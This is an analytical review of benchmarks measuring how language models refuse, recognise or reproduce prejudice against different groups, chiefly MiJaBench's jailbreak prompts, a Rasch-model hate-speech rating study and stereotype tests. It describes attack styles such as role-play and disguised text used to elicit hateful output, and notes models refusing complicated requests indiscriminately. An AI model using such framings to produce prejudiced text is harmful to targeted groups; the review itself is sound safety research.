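Each prompt started from a seed, a hateful statement about one group. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, turned the seed into a request for prejudiced text, placed it in a fictional setting and applied one of four attack styles, which include role-play, disguised text and reasoning exercises. Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language it appears in. The English prompts cover 13 groups and the Portuguese ones nine, so some groups appear in only one language, such as Mexicans in English and elderly people in Portuguese.

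In early versions, many prompts asked open questions about a group, and models answered by correcting the prejudice rather than refusing or complying. The researchers then told Qwen to present the prejudice as an established fact, so that a model would have to do one or the other. This makes responses easier to score but leaves models little room to dispute the prejudice, so MiJaBench mainly tests refusal.

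The main measure is the defence rate, the share of these adversarial prompts to which a model gives a safe response. A response counts as safe if the model refuses, changes the subject or offers only general safety advice. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels on 90.5 per cent of a sample of 2,112 responses.

That sample contained one apparent success and one apparent refusal for every combination of language, group, attack style and model. Its 1,248 English responses equal two for each combination of 13 groups, four styles and 12 models, so it seems to have left out two of the 14 models. These were probably the two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are missing from the paper's list of model versions.

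The researchers report the judges' accuracy for each language but not for each target group. A judge that misses a demeaning claim about disabled people, for example, would mark a harmful response as safe and make the model look more protective than it is.

### Which groups the models protected

The largest gap between groups within one model was 42 percentage points. GPT-4o mini gave safe responses to about 54 per cent of the English prompts about Black people but 12 per cent of those about people with mental disabilities. The odds of a safe response were between eight and nine times as high for the prompts about Black people.

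Across all 14 models, the mean defence rate was 25 per cent in English and 24 per cent in Portuguese. The table shows how far the rate for each group was from the mean, in percentage points, for the groups that both languages cover:

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
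| Native Americans or Indigenous Brazilians | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The groups at the top and bottom are the same in both languages, but the gap between them is less than half as large in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training is mostly in English, so models learn the priorities of English-language debate and apply them less strongly in other languages. The overall mean defence rate hardly changed, so a general fall in defence rates can't explain the smaller gap. But the rates of some individual models changed a lot. Gemini's fell from 58 per cent in English to 34 per cent in Portuguese, while that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 47 to 74 per cent.

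Among the groups with English prompts only, the researchers highlight Mexicans, who were about 2 points above the mean, and Chinese people, who were about 6 points below it. Both are frequent targets of xenophobia, so a model that rejected xenophobia in general should protect both. The gap between the two groups ranged from zero in some of the small Qwen models to 19 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Models gave harmful responses to nearly three-quarters of the prompts about Mexicans, so the paper exaggerates in calling their protection robust.

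The low rate for Chinese people is also a little surprising, because they were among the more protected nationalities in GPT-4o when Khorramrouz and Levy used the same templates for every group. Both results may be right, since GPT-4o mini is a different model and was given disguised requests here. Alternatively, the prompts about Chinese people may have been harder to recognize as hateful.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

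Brito and colleagues tested four sizes of model in each of three open families, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They measured inequality by the standard deviation of the defence rate across groups. In Qwen 3, the mean defence rate rose from 2 per cent in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16 per cent in the one with 32 billion, while the standard deviation rose more than fifteenfold, from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. *The Selective Safety Trap*, a conference abstract from the same project, calls this pattern an "Inverse Scaling of Equity".

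Much of that increase is a floor effect. When a model's mean defence rate is 2 per cent, no group can be more than 2 points below the mean. Even if the odds of a safe response are always four times as high for group A as for group B, the gap between their rates grows from about 3 points to 18 when the rate for B rises from 1 to 8 per cent.

Chance also accounts for a large part of the spread in the smallest Qwen model. With about 2,000 prompts per group, the standard error of a defence rate of 2 per cent is

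$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2000}} \approx 0.003$$

So a model that treated every group identically would still show a spread of about 0.003, compared with the reported 0.004.

A fairer comparison uses log-odds, which don't have a floor. If $p$ is the mean defence rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across groups, then

$$\text{spread in log-odds} \approx \frac{\sigma}{p(1-p)}$$

The last column of the next table applies this formula to the smallest and largest model in each family. The results are rough calculations from the published rates, and Brito and colleagues did not report them.

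| Model | Mean defence rate | Spread in percentage points | Approximate spread in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 9.5 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 10 | 0.40 |

On this scale, Qwen's spread grows by a factor of about 2.3. Subtracting the sampling noise lowers the smallest model's spread to about 0.13 and raises the factor to 3.6, so two- to fourfold is a reasonable summary. But the paper gives the smallest model's mean and standard deviation to only one digit. With that much rounding, the model's true spread could be almost zero, which would make the growth larger. The growth could also be smaller than estimated if the judges made errors. If they wrongly marked just 1 per cent of harmful responses as safe, half of the smallest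 model's apparent defences would be mistakes. These mistakes would probably be spread fairly evenly over the groups, so they would hide part of any real gap.

Some of the growth is probably real. In Qwen 3 32B, the odds of a safe response were about five times as high for Black people as for people with physical disabilities. If the same odds ratio held in the smallest model, which had a mean of about 2 per cent, the gap between those groups would be 3 or 4 points. In the published figures, however, both groups were within half a point of that model's mean.

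But most of the growth happens between the two smallest models. Qwen 3 4B already has a spread of about 0.4 in log-odds, and going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters adds little to it, although the spread in percentage points triples. Between the smallest and largest models, the log-odds spread grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in Gemma and about 1.5 in Llama.

Brito and colleagues also write that the defence rates for disabled people "stagnate" in the largest Qwen model, at 7 and 8 per cent. The rates were about 2 per cent in the smallest model, so the odds of a safe response increased roughly fourfold. The least protected groups therefore also improved, though much less than Black people, for whom the odds increased about 22-fold.

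The differences also may not be due to size alone, because the four Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) that may have had different safety training. The trend is not consistent in Portuguese either, where the spread was about 6 points in Gemma 3 12B but only 4 in Gemma 3 27B.

Even a real increase in log-odds would not show that larger models rely more on group-specific safeguards. If a larger model applies the same rule about harm to every group but judges severity better, its defence rates will differ more between groups whenever the prompts about some groups are more vicious than those about others.

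### The small Llama model

Llama 3.2 1B, with only about a billion parameters, is an exception to the pattern. Its mean defence rate of 36 per cent is higher than that of Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B or GPT-4o mini. Its spread of 5.9 points is close to the 6.2 points of Qwen 3 32B, but measured in log-odds it is little more than half as large. Brito and colleagues see the model as proof that a model's size does not make unequal protection inevitable.

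They are probably right about that, though the model's defence rates differ widely between groups. It gave safe responses to about 49 per cent of the prompts about LGBTQIA+ people and 27 per cent of those about Chinese people. These rates may also overstate its safety, because changing the subject counts as safe, and a small model can score well by failing to follow a complicated request. Such failures would depend little on the target group, so they would raise the model's defence rates and make them more equal.

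The Portuguese results give some reason to suspect that some of the smallest model's safe responses come from confusion. Its defence rate in Portuguese was 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the 3B model and 34 per cent for the 8B model. It would be odd for the smallest model to be so much better at recognizing hatred in a language that probably made up less of its training. Sorting its safe responses into refusals and irrelevant answers would show how much confusion contributes to its defence rate.

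### Different seeds for different groups

The main problem with MiJaBench is that each group's prompts were built from different hateful statements, or seeds, although the attack styles and settings were similar for all groups. A low defence rate for Chinese people could therefore mean that models protect them badly, or that the 2,000 statements about them were harder to recognize as hateful.

The English seeds come from *ToxiGen*. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) made this dataset by collecting examples of subtle hatred about each group from hate forums and Reddit, then having GPT-3 write more in the same style. The statements therefore reflect what people on those sites say about each group, which may typically be openly hostile for one group but sound like pity or concern for another. A model that applied one rule to everyone but missed indirect insults would then appear to neglect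 the second group.

The data set's statistics offer some support for this. Swear words and slurs appear in 2.7 per cent or less of the toxic statements about the five groups with the lowest defence rates, which are Native Americans, women, Chinese people, people with mental disabilities and people with physical disabilities. The share is 3.2 per cent or more for seven of the other eight groups and 2.0 per cent for the eighth, Muslims. These words are too rare to produce gaps of 20 points themselves, but their frequency may indicate how blunt the other statements are.

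Many of the statements that ToxiGen labels toxic may not be hateful. A statement gets that label if the examples given to GPT-3 were toxic, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate nearly 9,000 statements, the raters agreed with the toxic label for only 58 per cent of those from the ordinary generation method and 67 per cent of those from a method designed to fool toxicity filters. If MiJaBench chose its seed statements by these labels, some of its prompts started from statements that most people would consider harmless.

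Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, also found ToxiGen's toxicity labels "particularly noisy". They relabelled a sample of texts from ToxiGen and several social-media data sets, and annotators judged 75 per cent of the texts about Black people and 30 per cent of those about disabled people to be toxic. Those shares partly reflect which data set each text came from, so they don't measure the severity of MiJaBench's seeds, but they are in the same order as the defence rates. The shares for Mexicans and Chinese people were 39 and 38 per cent, so this kind of noise would not easily explain the gap between those two groups.

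Rewriting the seeds probably reduced the problem, because Qwen had instructions to name the group clearly and demand a prejudiced answer, which would make a mild seed harsher. But rewriting could not make different accusations equally serious, and a seed could be about the wrong group. For example, one published prompt about Middle Eastern people started from a statement about Muslims.

### What the researchers' checks cover

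Brito and colleagues tested whether the ranking of groups could be due to chance. For each model and group, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the existing prompts, with replacement, and recalculated the defence rate each time. The 95 per cent intervals extended at most about 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so chance is very unlikely to have produced the largest gaps. This method can't show whether some groups' seeds were harder than others', because each new sample came from the same seeds.

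About 31 per cent of the English bootstrap intervals included zero. A 95 per cent interval normally does so only if at least 2.5 per cent of the samples put the group on the other side of the model's mean. The paper's claim that no group crossed the mean in any sample therefore can't be right as stated. This matters little for the results for Black or disabled people, but the rankings of groups near the middle are less certain than the paper suggests.

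Average defence rates varied only from about 22 to 28 per cent across the 21 categories of fictional setting, compared with 7 to 39 per cent across attack styles. Brito and colleagues infer that the target's identity itself causes the unequal protection, whatever the setting. But each of these averages combines all the groups, so the comparison shows only that the setting has little effect on defence rates overall. Every setting also used seeds from the same collections, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the group from that of its prompts' difficulty.

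The Portuguese results are a better check because their seeds came from a different source. *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2025) started with 160 handwritten sentences about Black people and women, half of them toxic. It then used GPT-4o mini to write statements about nine groups, with the same set of rhetorical templates for each, and swapped the target group in some of the paraphrases. These seeds are more comparable across groups than those in ToxiGen, though they are not exact matches.

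Black people still had the highest average defence rate, and disabled people remained well below the mean, so the English seeds probably don't explain the whole gap between them. However, the gap shrank from about 20 points to 9, as we would expect if unequal seeds had produced part of the English gap. Weaker safety training in Portuguese would also shrink the gap, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

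### How matched prompts and anchors would help

More prompts of the same kind would not solve the problem, as the equation introduced earlier for target groups shows. Models gave safe responses to about 27 per cent of the English prompts about Mexicans and 19 per cent of those about Chinese people, a difference of roughly 0.5 in log-odds. The target effect $\gamma$ could be 0.5 higher for Chinese people, which would mean that models protect them less from equally recognizable insults. Or the average difficulty $\beta$ of the prompts about them could be 0.5 higher, with no difference in protection. Both explanations predict the same responses, because MiJaBench does not include a version of each prompt for every group.

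Researchers could instead write 200 seeds that make sense for any of the 13 groups and put each group's name into every seed. Adding the same setting and attack style to all versions of a seed would give them 2,600 prompts, about a tenth of the current English set. People would still need to rate the severity of each version.

A smaller set of matched prompts could also serve as anchors for the existing benchmark. If raters judged 50 matched prompts equally harmful for Mexicans and Chinese people, and models defended both groups equally well on them, the gap on the other prompts would probably come from the seeds. If the 0.5 gap also appeared on the anchors, unequal protection would be a much better explanation. The anchors would need to resemble the other prompts in length and attack style.

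### Have models memorized safeguards for particular groups?

MiJaBench contains evidence of group-specific safeguards that unequal seeds can't easily explain, although Brito and colleagues give it little attention. Some models gave safe responses more often for one group than another, while other models showed the opposite order on the same prompts. Llama 3.3 70B responded safely to 64 per cent of the English prompts about LGBTQIA+ people and 39 per cent of those about Jews, so the odds of a safe response were 2.8 times as high for LGBTQIA+ people. GPT-4o mini responded safely to 36 per cent of the prompts about LGBTQIA+ people and 41 per cent of those about Jews. Harder seeds about Jews might explain the lower rate for Jews in Llama, but they wouldn't also explain the higher rate in GPT-4o mini.

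The $\delta$ in the equation represents this disagreement between models. It seems to depend on the developer, since all four Llama models were below their own mean for Jews, while GPT-4o mini was 13 points above its mean and Gemini was 7 points above. Developers may weigh harms differently, but some models may also be better at recognizing indirect antisemitism. And because the four Llama models are related, they count as little more than one observation. Even so, these reversals are better evidence for group-specific safeguards than the average ranking is.

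The results do not establish that models have memorized these safeguards. Brito and colleagues attribute the ranking to safety data that reflect American public debate, but they did not examine those data or measure how salient each group is. Their explanation fits the high ranks of Black people and LGBTQIA+ people, but not the below-average defence rate for women in English, since sexism is often discussed in American debate. The paper's tuning experiment also raised the defence rate for a group absent from the tuning data, so safeguards can spread to groups that the data do not cover.

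The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the high defence rates for Black people come from a better understanding of racism or from a tendency to refuse any complicated request that mentions them.

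## Rating hate speech by target group

MiJaBench's prompts were based on different hateful statements for each group, and nobody had measured how hateful each statement was. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate social media comments that people had already rated for hatefulness. They then tested whether each model's ratings still depended on the target group after controlling for the human scores. The models had to recognize hatred rather than decline to write it, but the refusal studies lack a formal test of this kind.

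### The comments and their human raters

The comments come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built from 50,070 posts on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They recruited 11,143 people in the United States to rate the posts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Their scale of hatefulness runs from support for a group, through neutral remarks and hostility, to dehumanization, threats of violence and calls for genocide.

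Raters answered ten questions about each comment. Nine covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, claims of inferior or superior status, attack or defence, dehumanization, violence and genocide, and the tenth was whether the comment was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers. The raters also marked which groups the comment was about.

In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) removed raters who answered erratically, finished too quickly or failed other checks, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. Even these raters agreed only weakly on each question. Over 80 per cent of them were white, 85 per cent were straight and 42 per cent were Christian.

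### The many-facet Rasch model

The ordinary Rasch model has two facets, test-takers and items. A many-facet Rasch model adds others, in this case the raters:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = h_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives answer $k$ to question $i$ about comment $n$, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. The left side is the log-odds that the rater chooses, for example, "strongly agree" over "agree" when asked whether a comment is insulting.

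| Term | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_n$ | How hateful the comment is | More hateful answers |
| $d_i$ | How extreme the question is (genocide is more extreme than disrespect) | Less hateful answers |
| $s_j$ | The rater's severity, meaning how much it takes for the rater to call something hateful | Less hateful answers |
| $t_k$ | How hard it is to move up from the previous answer to this one | Less hateful answers |

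Suppose a comment scores 2, the question's difficulty and the rater's severity are both 0.5, and $t_k$ is zero. The log-odds are 1, so the rater picks the more hateful of the two answers 73 per cent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.5 would pick each answer equally often. Because the model estimates severity separately, a comment does not get a low score just because its raters had high severity.

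Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted this model to the human ratings. They then fixed each comment's score and each question's difficulty at the values from that fit, so the language models' ratings could not change them. On this scale, all nine language models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

### Adding the target group

Differential rater functioning is the equivalent of DIF for raters. It occurs when a rater's severity depends on which group is being rated, as when an examiner marks girls' essays more strictly than boys' essays of the same quality. To test for it, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of language model $j$ and target group $m$:

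$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = h_n - d_i - s_j - t_k - b_{jm}$$

If $b_{jm}$ is positive, a comment about that group must be more hateful than usual before the model flags it. The study reports the odds ratio $e^{b}$. A ratio above 1 means the model flags comments about the group less readily than predicted, and a ratio below 1 means it flags them more readily. In the example above, a $b$ of 0.4 would give a ratio of about 1.5 and lower the chance of the more hateful answer from 73 to 65 per cent.

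The prediction depends on the model's general severity. According to the software's manual, Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, the program first estimates the main terms, then calculates the interactions from what those terms leave unexplained. A model that is severe overall could therefore have a ratio above 1 for gay people and still flag comments about them more readily than a typical human does.

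The equation also leaves out a term for the group, which such analyses often include. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide to these methods for language examiners, Thomas Eckes includes both this term and one for each rater's departure from it. Sachdeva and Boudol include only the second, so their $b$ combines the two effects that the equation for refusals separates into $\gamma$, the effect shared by all models, and $\delta$, the departure of one model.

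### Which comments the models flagged more readily

Sachdeva and Boudol gave each of the nine models the same 5,990 comments once. At least four people had rated each comment, and at least three-quarters of them had agreed on a single target. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were available only through their developers' services. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have downloadable weights. Refusals cannot explain the results, because Gemini declined only 44 comments, Kimi 104 and the other models none.

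The results cover 14 target groups, defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexuality. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had a significant interaction. The paper does not state which significance level this count uses, but even at 10 per cent, the loosest level it marks, chance would produce only about 13.

All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. Most models with higher scores on a general capability index also flagged comments about Black people less readily, while all those with lower scores flagged them more readily. Llama and Grok had the most significant interactions.

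The result for Black people is the most useful for separating the two hypotheses. An error in the human scores would move every model's term in the same direction, so it could not alone explain why some models are stricter and others more lenient. But there are only nine models, and the more capable ones may also be newer or have had different training. The same split could also appear if the models all apply one general rule with different levels of skill. For example, if a capable model recognizes a friendly use of a slur between Black speakers and a weaker one reacts to the word, their ratings would differ even though neither has a special safeguard for Black people.

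### How large the differences are

With this many ratings, even very small differences can be statistically significant. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that the smallest group had about 53 comments and the largest about 796, with ten answers per comment. If each answer is about as informative as a yes-or-no choice with a 28 per cent chance of "yes", an odds ratio of about 1.05 would be significant at the 5 per cent level for the largest group, and one of about 1.21 for the smallest. A ratio of 1.05 would lower the chance of the more hateful answer from 50 to 49 per cent, which would hardly matter to a moderator.

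The tests probably also overstate the evidence. A model answers all ten questions about a comment in one response, so if it misreads a joke, it is likely to get several of them wrong. Ten answers about one comment therefore provide less evidence than ten answers about different comments. If the ten answers were perfectly correlated, the standard errors would be about three times too small.

The ETS cut-offs for school tests, expressed as odds ratios, are about 1.5 for a difference worth noting and 1.9 for a large one, or 0.65 and 0.53 in the other direction. Winsteps' *DIF*, a guide from the same software publisher, advises researchers to consider size as well as significance and to adjust such cut-offs to their own data. Counting how many of the 82 interactions reach these cut-offs would show their importance better than counting the statistically significant ones.

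Differences between target groups can also be compared with the effects of changing the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting genocide first, GPT-OSS became more severe by an odds ratio of 1.84. If it had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, it would now choose the more hateful one 35 per cent of the time. Three other models also became significantly more severe. Asking the questions one at a time made MiniMax less severe by 0.63, an odds ratio of about 1.9. These checks measured general severity, so it is unknown whether the differences between target groups would survive the same changes. If a target effect of 1.2 disappeared when the questions were reordered, it would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything about the group.

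Comments about different groups may also be hateful in different ways. The language models were more likely than people to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88 per cent of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as violent, but 75 per cent of the people and only 11 per cent of the models called it genocidal. If comments about one group are more often violent, a model will appear less sensitive to that group even if it reads every comment equally literally. Adding the models' differences from people on each question to the equation for target groups would help to separate the effect of the question from that of the group.

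### The limits of a human yardstick

Human scores cannot show whether a model is fair to every group unless the human raters were. Let $c_m$ be the amount by which the human raters overstate the hatefulness of comments about group $m$, and $u_{jm}$ the amount by which model $j$ does. Leaving aside the model's general severity,

$$b_{jm} = c_m - u_{jm}$$

If people overstate the hatefulness of comments about gay people by 0.3 and a model does not, the model's odds ratio will be about 1.35, and it will look lenient even though it is more accurate than the human raters. A ratio of 1 means only that the model has the same bias, if any, as the human raters.

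The many-facet model corrects for raters who are strict about everything, but not for raters who are strict about some groups and lenient about others. The comment scores have a reliability of 94 per cent, but Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters can agree on a biased assessment. All nine models are compared with the same scores, so their agreement about Muslims is weaker evidence than nine separate findings would be. If the human raters underrated hostility to Muslims, that could produce the same result in all nine models.

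There is good evidence that people's ratings depend on the target. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied 4,276 of the corpus's raters who had judged comments about both Black and white people. They estimated each rater's severity separately for the two kinds of comment. For the median Black rater, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people, after adjusting for its hatefulness. For the median white rater they were 0.97 times as high. (In this study a ratio above 1 means that the rater flags comments more readily, the opposite of its meaning for the language models.)

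White raters may be close to 1 partly because they made up most of the pool and so largely determined the scale. If a scale built by Black raters differed from it by the full gap between the two medians, every model's odds ratio for comments about Black people, relative to those about white people, would be nearly 50% higher. A ratio of 0.9 would become about 1.3, and the model would seem less sensitive to comments about Black people instead of more sensitive.

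Sachdeva and colleagues call this pattern annotator identity sensitivity. They avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed right answer and members of a group may notice an insult that others miss. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to flag comments about their own group, but Latino raters were not. Sensitivity to comments about Black people also varied with raters' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not with their income or education.

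Other studies suggest that the differences go beyond race and general strictness. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which uses the same corpus, interprets the racial differences as differences in the cues of meaning that accompany high ratings. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) links raters' judgments to their age and personality. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the identities of different kinds of rater and found that the models' biases differed significantly from those of the people they imitated. Having a model answer as a gay or Black rater would therefore be a poor substitute for recruiting more such raters.

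Using human ratings as the benchmark may partly explain the result for gay people. People sometimes use slurs about their own group affectionately, and outsiders can mistake this for hatred. If the mostly straight raters made this mistake and the language models did not, the models would seem too lenient. The raters also appear to have had help spotting slurs, since Kennedy and colleagues tagged known slurs for their own classifier to give it information comparable to what the raters had. The published instructions to the nine language models do not mention such tags. Human scores could therefore be higher for groups targeted by many well-known slurs.

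Subtracting one model's $b$ from another's removes $c_m$, because both are measured against the same human scores, so comparisons between models are safer than claims about how all models rate comments about a group. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the language models' ratings alone, which ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.916). Testing for target effects on that scale would remove most of what the models have in common and leave the differences between them.

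### From recognizing hatred to refusing it

A model can recognize a hateful comment and still write one on request. The instructions in this study told each model that it was a tool for identifying hate speech and supplied a definition, whereas a user who wants abuse may hide the request in a story. A model might also be more sensitive to hatred of one group when rating comments, but more likely to refuse to write abuse about another. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also tested in MiJaBench, gave safe responses there more often to prompts about LGBTQIA+ people than to prompts about Jews. In the rating study, models were usually more sensitive to comments about Jews and less sensitive to those about gay people. To find out whether recognizing hate speech and refusing to write it are related, researchers could ask the same models to rate a set of comments and to write similar ones, then check whether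 the models refuse more often for the groups with lower thresholds for hatred.

The study cannot show that safety tuning caused its target effects either, because it did not include any model before tuning. Models could have learned from ordinary text that remarks about Muslims are often hostile. Sachdeva and Boudol hypothesize that safety training makes models label almost any negative language near a group's name as hate speech. Comparing one model's ratings of the comments before and after tuning would test this hypothesis and also cancel the errors in the human scores.

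The results only partly fit the idea that safety tuning covers salient groups better. Muslims and Jews are prominent in debates about prejudice, and they were the religious groups that models most often refused to insult. But gay and Black people are prominent in those debates too, and the more capable models were mostly less sensitive to comments about both. Differences in the human ratings used for comparison might explain the result for gay people, in which case the models could be protecting them as well as any other group. If that result held with more gay raters, and with slurs marked for both people and models, salience alone would not explain well which hate speech models recognize.

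## Disagreement with stereotypes, stated and implied

A user may also state a prejudice and ask a model whether it agrees. The model can agree, disagree, hedge or refuse to answer. Many fairness tests group these four responses into two categories. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT models stereotyped statements about 24 groups on 16 topics, collected 25 responses to each prompt and calculated the share that agreed, so refusals and disagreements have the same effect on the score. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) treats neutrality as the fair response, whether the model refuses or avoids a definite choice.

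An invented example shows what such scores can hide. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to the same claims about each of two groups:

| Target group | Agree | Hedge | Disagree | Refuse | Total without agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 95 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 70 | 95 |

The agreement rate is 5 per cent for both groups, but the model rejects the claims about group A five times as often. Among the responses that engage with the claim, 6 per cent agree about group A and 17 per cent about group B. If a rewording stopped the refusals, agreement about group B might rise much more than agreement about group A. But agreement about group B might stay low, since the model may refuse to discuss the claims it would reject most firmly.

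*How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) scored refusal separately from toxicity. It gave seven open chat models 12 unfinished questions, such as "Why are", about each of 171 groups. Llama 2 refused 72 per cent of the time and Starling 7 per cent, but a toxicity classifier flagged only one of Llama 2's responses and none of Starling's, so models can evidently avoid toxic responses without refusing. Across the seven models, questions about peoples and ethnicities drew both the most refusals and the most toxic responses. Ranking categories by refusals alone would therefore have made the one with the most toxic responses look the safest.

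Refusal and disagreement are also hard to tell apart automatically. Leidinger and Rogers estimated Mistral's refusal rate at 62 per cent by matching opening phrases and at 37 per cent with a classifier. One of the phrases they matched was "I don't think it's appropriate", which could easily begin a disagreement, and the responses stopped after 20 tokens, which may be too few to show the difference.

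### The same groups in seven tasks

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Enkrypt AI, tested whether stereotyping depends on the task. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine axes of identity, including caste, accent and country. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi-K2 and two versions of Grok 4.1. A model's stereotype score is the share of its answers that match the expected stereotype, leaving out refusals and off-topic responses. Averaging the published scores over the seven models gives:

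| Task | Type | Stereotypical answer | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose who gets a role or benefit | Explicit | The privileged person gets it | 0.99 |
| Judge which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | The one that demeans the marginalized person | 0.54 |
| Write a short text about two groups | Semi-explicit | The text favours one group in tone or argument | 0.61 |
| Complete a sentence | Implicit | The completion contains a stereotype | 0.90 |
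| Fill in a blank | Implicit | "Brahmin" for someone "pure and sacred" | 0.99 |
| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | The stereotyped continuation | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Implicit | The marginalized person gets the lower one | 0.63 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes when a test is explicit and reproduce them when it is implicit, but their scores don't follow this pattern. An explicit task has one of the two highest mean scores, an implicit task has the lowest, and four of the seven models averaged higher on the explicit tasks. GPT-5.4-mini both refused more and stereotyped more on the prompts about roles and benefits, which test for bias most openly, than on the sentence completions. It refused 23 per cent of those prompts, but all the answers it gave followed the stereotype. It refused under 2 per cent of the sentence completions, and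 57 per cent of its answers contained a stereotype.

The study does show that a model's score depends heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when judging plausibility and 0.99 when filling in blanks. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, however. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral throughout, but a model that picked at random among three continuations would score only 0.33, and a sentence completion has no fixed set of options. Some prompts also ask for the most logical answer, or for one based on common perceptions. A model can answer these prompts using its knowledge that people have traditionally considered Brahmins pure, without endorsing the idea.

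Exclusions also make some scores less reliable. The task of choosing who gets a role or benefit had 2,478 prompts, but GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.00 is based on only 136 answers.

### Whether less-studied groups fare worse

Kumar and colleagues also compared the nine axes with the number of published benchmarks for each:

| Axis | Stereotype score | Refusal rate | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
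| Political affiliation | 0.84 | 9.6% | 2 |
| Social class | 0.76 | 12.3% | 2 |
| Caste | 0.73 | 17.4% | 1 |
| Health | 0.72 | 6.9% | 2 |
| Language and accent | 0.71 | 12.6% | 1 |
| Gender | 0.65 | 13.5% | 8 |
| Country | 0.65 | 12.9% | 1 |
| Race | 0.61 | 18.1% | 7 |
| Religion | 0.58 | 17.7% | 4 |

Less-studied axes fare worse on average. The six with one or two benchmarks have a mean score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other three, and their mean is higher in every model. But country, with one benchmark, scores about the same as gender, with eight, and among the less-studied axes, those with two benchmarks score higher than those with one. The correlation between an axis's number of benchmarks and its score is about −0.54, which is not significant with only nine axes.

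The researchers accept that they can't show that a lack of benchmarks causes stereotyping. The axes also differ in content, since linking a party to its ideology may be accurate, but linking a caste to dirtiness is a slur. Refusals don't closely follow the number of benchmarks either, since models refused prompts about caste almost as often as those about race and religion. The choice of groups and questions probably matters too. In *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of Indian identities, models refused religious stereotypes especially rarely.

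The fill-in-the-blank prompts allow a closer comparison because some contain flattering descriptions and others insulting ones. For race, models refused 13.6 per cent of the insulting prompts and 3.4 per cent of the flattering ones. For country, they refused 5.7 per cent of the insulting prompts and 0.2 per cent of the flattering ones. Kumar and colleagues think the tuning is flawed because it blocks insults to marginalized groups but lets models praise privileged ones. A general rule about harm could produce the same difference, because insults usually do more harm than praise.

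The gap between refusal rates for insulting and flattering prompts is about twice as large for race as for country in percentage points. But the odds of refusing an insulting prompt are about 4.5 times those of refusing a flattering one for race, and roughly 30 times for country, so which axis looks better protected depends on the scale. Accent is a more convincing case of neglect, because the refusal rates are 1.7 per cent for insulting prompts and 1.3 per cent for flattering ones, an odds ratio of only 1.3.

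### Abstention mistaken for fairness

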